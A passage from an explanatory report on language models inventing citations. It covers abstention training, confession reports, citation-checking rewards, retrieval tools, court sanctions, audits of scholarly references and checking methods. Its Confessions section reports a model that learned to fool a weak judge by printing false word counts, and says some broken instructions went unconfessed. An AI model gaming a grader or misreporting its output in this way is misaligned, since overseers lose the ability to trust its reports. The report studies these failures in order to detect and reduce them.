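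A change of format can also undo the training. Another model in *DeclineCraft* had learned to abstain when answering from memory, but when given retrieved documents it scored 45 per cent, less than the 49 per cent of the model it was built on. In *PhantomFill*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to invent a customer's views but readily invented a crowd's, which suggests that caution can be just as narrow in a commercial model.

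General progress doesn't seem to teach models to abstain when they don't know. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were no better at abstaining. In the Tülu models, post-training as a whole improved abstention, but the stage that used a program to check answers and rewarded correct ones made it worse. This would be expected if "I don't know" earned no reward.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty in a separate output. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report on its own answer when a system message requests one. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score does not affect the answer's reward. During training, a model could therefore be rewarded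 for an answer with an impressive invented citation and again for admitting in the report that the citation was invented.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect models to confess even when the judge is easy to fool. If a false report fools the judge half the time and a true admission convinces it more often, telling the truth earns more reward. OpenAI tested this by asking a model for sentences of exact lengths and using a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by printing false word counts after its sentences. Its confessions, however, became more honest, and by the end of training it admitted nearly all of its failures.

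Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all answers. If it had broken them in a fifth of its answers, for example, 22 per cent of those failures would have gone unreported.

The tests covered hallucination in general, but neither post reports results for citations. OpenAI says most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model that wrongly credits a paper to a famous researcher because of a strong association would therefore probably not confess the error. It seems more likely to confess to supplying a docket number without any basis. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions, which come after the answer, report faults but don't prevent them.

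### Rewards for sources that exist

Software can check whether a cited paper exists more easily than it can check most facts, so developers can make this check part of the reward. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports with a search tool, rewards the share of cited identifiers that match documents the model retrieved, so eight matches out of ten earn 0.8 for this part of the reward. Another language model judges whether the cited documents support each claim fully, partly or not at all. A claim with no citation gets full credit only if it doesn't need one, so the model can't avoid the check by omitting citations.

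Both parts are necessary. A reward only for existing sources would teach a model to cite any real document, relevant or not. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, uses an even weaker check. Its base score for citations is +1 if the in-text citations match the reference list and −1 if they don't, so a non-existent paper would pass if it appeared in both places.

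*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that belongs at a given point in a passage. The model has to choose from papers it has retrieved, each with a record in the Semantic Scholar database, so it cannot invent a paper, though it can still choose the wrong one. The reward depends on recovering the paper that the original author cited, which is a reasonable stand-in for relevance, though other papers might have served as well.

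These checks suit scholarly papers better than court cases. In Naboulsi's study, almost all academic and medical citations could be checked against the databases, while legal citations were uncheckable almost a hundred times as often. Rejecting uncheckable citations in training would penalize the model for citing real cases, but accepting them would mean that inventing obscure court cases carried the least risk of a penalty.

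### Searching instead of remembering

*DR Tulu* and *ATTRICITE* both depend on retrieval, the main alternative to training a model to abstain. Retrieval works well when a program fetches the official record for the model to copy. Rao and Callison-Burch had models write references using ordinary web search, then looked up each paper in a bibliographic service and had the models correct their entries. The share of entirely correct references rose from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent, and only 0.8 per cent of correct fields became wrong. When the models could call the same service while searching and writing, the gain was smaller and 4.8 per cent of correct fields became wrong.

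That experiment began with the title of a real paper, but a lawyer usually begins with a legal question, so the tool also has to find a relevant case and describe it correctly. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested commercial tools that search legal databases before answering, some of which their makers had advertised as avoiding hallucinations or giving "hallucination-free" citations. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. GPT-4 without such a database hallucinated more often. The count includes invented cases, false statements of law and real sources that don't support the claim. The products have changed since 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's versions perform.

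Errors remain with retrieval because the search supplies a real document, but the model still describes what it shows. Search tools look for text on the same subject as the question, and a decision that rejects an argument discusses the same subject as one that accepts it. A model can therefore copy the name, volume and page of a case correctly and get its outcome backwards, as happened with one decision in the brief before Judge Elrod.

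Retrieval also doesn't remove the need to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds no clear answer, a test that gives no points for "I don't know" still rewards guessing.

A model may be more likely to guess when a search finds something nearly relevant. *CLADE* (2026) gave small models pages that named the answer, pages that gave only its general category, and pages with no information about it. OLMo 2 declined to answer 45 per cent of questions when the page had no information about the answer, but 18 per cent when it gave the category. When three of these models answered from a category page, they were right 46 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 84 to 95 per cent when the page named the answer.

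Part of the difference arose because the questions with category pages were harder. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that a category page raised abstention by about 14 percentage points less than a silent page did, and the difference almost disappeared for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The study did not test references, but a search for a half-remembered article could easily return a similar page, such as the author's profile or the journal's home page, which confirms the name and the field without listing the article.

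## Invented references in court filings and journals, and who catches them

Models still invent references despite training and search tools, so lawyers, judges, authors and reviewers have to catch them. Court rulings and published papers give some idea of how many get through and what they look like.

### Court rulings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of rulings on AI-generated falsehoods in court filings. It had 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

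The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. But he relies partly on referrals and searches, so he may still find more rulings from recent months. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The database doesn't count filings without errors, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

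Lawyers can come across an invented case without opening a chatbot. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court in 2026. The case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

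Getting caught doesn't always lead to better checking. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had to correct a brief that cited fake cases, and that the corrected version contained more fake cases.

Penalties are often modest. A federal court in Delaware discovered invented authorities in a brief and found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct. The magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local lawyer, who said he had received the brief at the last minute, took responsibility for its errors and was not fined. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course, but still granted part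 of the lawyer's motion.

### Papers and preprints

The largest estimate for science comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

The researchers searched for each title in two large indexes of scholarly works. They then filtered out non-academic sources, repaired badly extracted titles and searched Google Scholar for the rest. A missing title doesn't prove that a reference is invented, because the indexes lack some real works and software misreads some references. But the share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers therefore took that level as the normal rate of such errors and counted only the excess:

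estimated share invented = share unmatched now − share unmatched before language models were in wide use

For example, if 1.0 per cent of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4 per cent had none in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.4 per cent. The method estimates a total but doesn't identify which references are invented. The table gives the results for August 2025.

| Collection | Share of references invented (%) | Number that month |
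|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27 | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. This estimate assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. If authors had started citing more works that the indexes cover badly, such as very recent preprints, the estimate would include some real works.

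Other evidence links the rise to AI. On arXiv, papers whose abstracts had more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked references from four computing conferences with software and then by hand. They looked for references whose titles didn't exist at the place cited, and found none in the 2021 proceedings and 38, across 13 papers, in the 2025 proceedings. Some of the 38 were reworded titles of real works. The conferences required papers to disclose any use of AI for citations, but none of the papers did.

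An audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues arrived at much lower figures. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), it covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

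By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference had risen by at least 2 percentage points in every collection. That is about nine times the *Lancet* rate for 2025. The main reason is probably that the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which left out about 28 million of the 126 million references. It also counted a reference only if its identifier led to a different work and its title was missing from the major databases, so its rate is a minimum. Both audits show a steep rise, but neither proves that a model wrote any particular reference. Paper mills, which sell fake research, could have produced some of them.

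Existing safeguards stop only a minority. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and by August 2025 about 2.2 per cent of the references in such manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But the moderators accept far more papers than they reject, so an estimated 78.8 per cent of invented references got through. (Moderators don't systematically check references, so this is not the failure rate of a check.)

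The researchers also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there. That figure may be somewhat high if it includes real works that the indexes lack, since a journal would have no reason to remove those.

### An audit that found the wrong references

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 surveys of research on language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's other numbers, İlter re-examined the data and withdrew the result in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which puts the rate of fabricated references at 0.14 per cent, or 13 out of 9,012.

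The original software read the references from PDF files. Where a PDF lost the space after a DOI, the software treated the following words as part of the DOI, which then didn't work, and labelled the reference a hallucination. It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. For the re-audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files and examined 326 doubtful ones individually, with help from Claude. None of the 939 citations that the original software had labelled phantoms was fabricated. Most of the actual fabrications were in papers from which it had extracted nothing.

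When fabrications are this rare, even a fairly accurate tool can flag more real references than invented ones. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the real references in İlter's sample, it would raise about 90 false alarms while looking for 13 fabrications. Xu and colleagues had the same problem when they checked 2.2 million references from eight AI and security conferences. Their software flagged 2,530, and sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing them. Only 739 were invalid. The share of papers with an invalid reference was 1.61 per cent in 2025, up from an average of 0.89 per cent in the previous five years.

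İlter's correction doesn't overturn the estimate by Zhao and colleagues, because subtracting the old level also removes false alarms that occur at a steady rate. His rate is lower than theirs for arXiv, but it is less certain than its published range of 0.08 to 0.25 per cent suggests, because that range treats each reference as independent and 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers. Excluding the paper with seven of them would cut the rate by about half.

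Most papers have no invented references, and those that do usually have a few among many real ones. The two audits seem to differ on how the inventions are distributed, as Zhao and colleagues describe them as spread thinly over many papers, while İlter finds them clustered in a few. But even in İlter's two worst papers, only about 2 per cent of the references were fabricated. Those papers would belong to the group that grew most in Zhao and colleagues' larger audit, in which up to a tenth of the references had no match.

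İlter calls nine of the thirteen fabrications *chimeric*, because they combine parts of real publications. One credits Zhang, Chen and Zhao with a 2024 conference paper whose title begins "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment". REPE is a real method, but Zhu, Cheng and four others published it under another title at a different conference. The DOI in the invented reference has the correct prefix for the publisher. Another reference gives the correct identifier for a well-known paper on a method called Self-Refine, but adds "with GPT-4" to the title and has an invented author list.

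Models produce these same kinds of recombination in tests. İlter notes that no one can tell from the references alone who or what produced them, since an author working from memory could make some of the same mistakes. But two of the invented co-authors appear on more than one reference in the same paper, which is hard to explain as independent slips.

### Prominent authors, small teams

Invented references closely follow layout conventions, but their author lists differ from real ones. Zhao and colleagues linked the names in arXiv papers' references to profiles of real researchers. Names in invented references were 22.2 per cent less likely to match a profile. Those that did match belonged to researchers with 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than authors in comparable real references.

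The invented references also listed fewer authors. In many sciences the last author is usually more senior than the first, but this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in the invented references.

The invented author lists look more like the result of familiarity than of a pull towards authority. Either could explain the prominent names, because prominent researchers also appear more often in training text. But a model that favoured authoritative-looking references would probably put a senior researcher last, where readers in those fields expect one. A model trained mostly on citations shortened to one or two names would tend to produce small teams with no clear order of seniority, and the invented lists are closer to this pattern.

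The small teams also fit an earlier result, in which models asked who wrote single-author papers added extra names. If a model writes author lists of a typical length regardless of the paper, it will name too many authors for a single-author paper and too few for one by a large team.

Authors may contribute to the skew. All these references came from submitted papers, and an author may be more likely to keep a suggested reference if the name on it is familiar. The matching may also exaggerate the difference, because a profile that mixes up several people with the same name has more publications and more chances of an accidental match. The researchers reduced this risk by accepting a match only if the citing paper was close to the matched author's subject.

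Something similar happens in court, though only individual examples are available. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that a barrister in London relied on an invented ruling under a senior judge's name in a dispute between two Nigerian oil companies. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January that invented rulings could harm the reputation of the judges credited with them, AFP reported.

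### Which inventions come to light

Most known invented references come from court filings and journals, but this doesn't show that models invent more of them in those settings. Readers can look up a case or an article, and in court the opposing side has a strong reason to do so.

Even for courts, the record is selective. Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that his database covers cases in which the court found or implied that a citation was invented, and generally leaves out those in which a party merely alleged it. A case is therefore included only if someone notices the citation, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the ruling. In October 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases were American, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there.

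Counts also vary with the definition. Bot Mutiny reports that journalists who searched published judgments for England and Wales found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a tracker of suspected and confirmed UK cases had reached 100 by October.

Other kinds of writing are harder to check. In June 2026, Techdirt carried an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about a news site that had quoted five EFF experts who don't exist. The EFF could easily tell because it knows who works there. If the site had quoted an invented shopkeeper, probably nobody would have known enough to object.

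Suppose models put 1,000 invented references into court filings and 1,000 into office reports, and readers catch half of those in the filings but only 2 per cent of those in the reports. The public would then hear of 500 from court filings and 20 from office reports, even though both contained the same number. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse outside science, where checking is harder, but they have no data for other fields.

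News reports about fake cases therefore can't show that models prefer authoritative forms. In *PhantomFill*, many models invented public reactions to social media posts just as readily, although such reactions carry no particular authority. Audits also catch some invented references more easily than others. A title unlike any other is easy to find, but an audit may count a slightly altered copy of a real reference as a typing error. İlter's first automatic pass missed eight of the thirteen fabrications this way.

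### What authors and reviewers check

People can trust a citation without reading its source. In *Search Arena*, voters gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones. Researchers seem to trust reference lists in a similar way. Xu and colleagues surveyed 97 researchers, recruited through social media and by emailing authors and reviewers at the eight conferences, and dropped three for inconsistent answers.

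Of the remaining 94, 41.5 per cent said they copied reference entries without checking them. Among those who used AI tools, 17.3 per cent had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 41.3 per cent said they came across invented citations often or very often. Only 30 respondents answered as reviewers. Of these, 76.7 per cent did not check references thoroughly, and 80 per cent had never suspected a fake one in a submission.

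More than three quarters of respondents called invented citations a major problem or a critical crisis, and about as many thought peer review was poor at catching citation errors. But 91.5 per cent held authors primarily responsible, which may be one reason reviewers don't check citations. People who answer such surveys probably care more than average about the subject, and they may overstate how careful they are, so actual checking could be worse than the survey suggests.

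Authors who need the most help may also be the least able to notice an invented reference. In the larger audit, Zhao and colleagues found that the last authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62.1 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than the last authors on comparable papers. Papers by one person or a small team also had more invented references, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

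The survey measured habits, so it can't show how well a careful reader would spot invented references by sight. Some published ones are crude. One paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*, with no volume or page. One of İlter's fabrications lists an author called "The AI Guy". Others, such as the REPE reference, contain nothing that would alert a reader who didn't already know the paper.

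### Clues in the text of a reference

Software can partly distinguish invented references from real ones by their text alone. Naser trained a classifier on 27 features of the text, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and the presence of a DOI. Its AUROC was 0.876 on references it had not trained on. When Naser trained it on references from nine models and tested it on references from the tenth, the AUROC averaged 0.834 and ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

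No single feature was very informative, and the best, the year, scored only 0.619. References without a confident match had slightly fewer authors on average than those with one (1.81 against 2.07) and included "et al." less often (5 per cent against 22). Invented references that reached publication also list few authors.

But the classifier may not have learned to recognise invented references. Naser himself estimates that 58.3 per cent of the references he labelled as hallucinated are probably real works that narrowly missed his matching threshold. His matching score also depends partly on the author names and year, which are among the features the classifier relies on most.

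Another difficulty is that Naser supplied lists of papers in some prompts. If each model picked five papers from every list, about 30,000 of the 40,529 confirmed references were copied from those lists. The classifier could then score well by recognising how the lists were formatted, including where they used "et al." A fairer test would use only references that models had recalled, with labels that people had checked.

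### Asking again, or asking another model

Invented references tend to change from one run to the next, so keeping only those that come up more than once may help filter them out. Naser found a confident match for 28.6 per cent of references that a model produced in only one of three runs, and for 88.9 per cent of those it produced in at least two. The match rate was 16.5 per cent for titles that only one of the ten models produced, 87.4 per cent for titles that two produced, and 95.6 per cent for titles that three or more produced.

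The supplied lists probably inflate these figures too. If ten models choose from the same list of real papers, many will choose the same ones, and all of those will exist. Repeated references were also more often real in the tests by Xu and colleagues and by Mobini and colleagues, which supplied no such lists, so repetition is evidence that a reference is real even if the percentages are too high.

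Filtering citations by agreement has two drawbacks. It discards real but little-known papers that a model names only once, and those may be the ones a researcher most needs. It also keeps errors that follow from a strong association, such as GPT-4's invented textbook by Hillier and Lieberman, because other models may have learned the same association.

### Looking references up

A database search tests whether a cited work exists, which the citation's wording and repetition can't do. But automatic tools make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from works they couldn't find to incorrect DOIs.

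| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47 |

Almost a third of the references in this test had problems, a far higher share than in published papers. If 30 of 10,000 references were invented, close to the rate in PubMed Central, and RefChecker performed as it did here, it would catch 29 of them but also flag about 5,000 good references. Only about one flag in 175 would be right. The test covered three documents, too few for a reliable estimate. Bad PDF extraction caused some of the errors, so the tools may do better with cleaner input, but an editor still couldn't reject a paper because of a flag alone.

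Chat assistants may be able to search for references and flag invented ones. In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) planted 10 non-existent references and 10 with altered details among 80 others from student dissertations. They told two assistants to look up every reference in named databases. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 non-existent references, and Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 9, missing one whose title was close to that of a real publication. Both were less reliable on the altered details, and the researchers don't report how many good references the assistants wrongly flagged.

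Xu and colleagues had much worse results when they asked 13 older models to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references. The average accuracy was 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. ERNIE, the best at 56 per cent, caught every invalid reference but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones. The researchers turned on online search through a third-party service, where it may not have worked as it does in the developers' own products. The invalid references also came from published papers, where an altered title can closely resemble a real one. A user should therefore ask an assistant for a link to the record it found, and open it, instead of accepting the assistant's judgment.

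Databases are also becoming less reliable as evidence that a cited work exists. Google Scholar lists works that it knows only from other papers' references, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these match no real publication. Xu and colleagues traced a wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix through 16 papers, and found that a "cite" button on a conference website still produced it. Bienz and colleagues found one cited title only on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload papers. The document there had empty figures, and someone had uploaded it on the day submissions to the citing paper's conference were due.

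Legal databases have a similar problem. Judges quote invented citations to condemn them, so a text search can find the citation in a genuine ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* discusses how the databases present these invented citations.

### Which fields to check first

For an article, the title is the best field to check first, because it is often wrong in an invented reference, can be looked up in seconds, and is seldom badly wrong in a careful human one. Most entirely invented references have a title that matches no real work. The match should be almost word for word, since a search for the altered Self-Refine title would probably bring up the real paper.

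The next thing to check is the full author list. Models often get co-authors wrong even when they recall the paper, and checking only the first author can mislead because that is the name they are most likely to get right. Small errors are weak evidence that a reference was invented, since Bienz and colleagues often found misspelled or missing names. But they found references with more than half the authors wrong only in the 2025 proceedings, where there were 46.

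A DOI or other identifier is useful only if the reader opens it and compares the title and authors with those in the reference. A correct prefix isn't evidence that the reference is real, and even a working link may lead to a different paper, or to a real paper that the reference misdescribes. The year is the least useful field to check, because models usually get it right for real papers, and in an invented reference it often fits the volume number.

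If the title search finds nothing, the work may still be real but missing from the index. The volume and page numbers can then be checked against the journal's own table of contents, which shows what appears there. Conference proceedings can be checked the same way. Xu and colleagues went through the full 2021 programme of one conference to confirm that a paper called "Heimdallr" was not in it.

The volume, reporter and page of a court citation should be checked first, because together they point to one place in the printed reports. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge exposed the invented citations by looking at what was printed in those places. The case name comes next. An invented case can have a plausible court and year, as *Varghese* did, so these are poor tests by themselves.

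Hicks describes a free citation lookup tool on the website CourtListener. A version for developers checks all the citations in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million. A citation missing from the collection needs a further search, because no collection is complete, and any case the tool finds still needs to be read.
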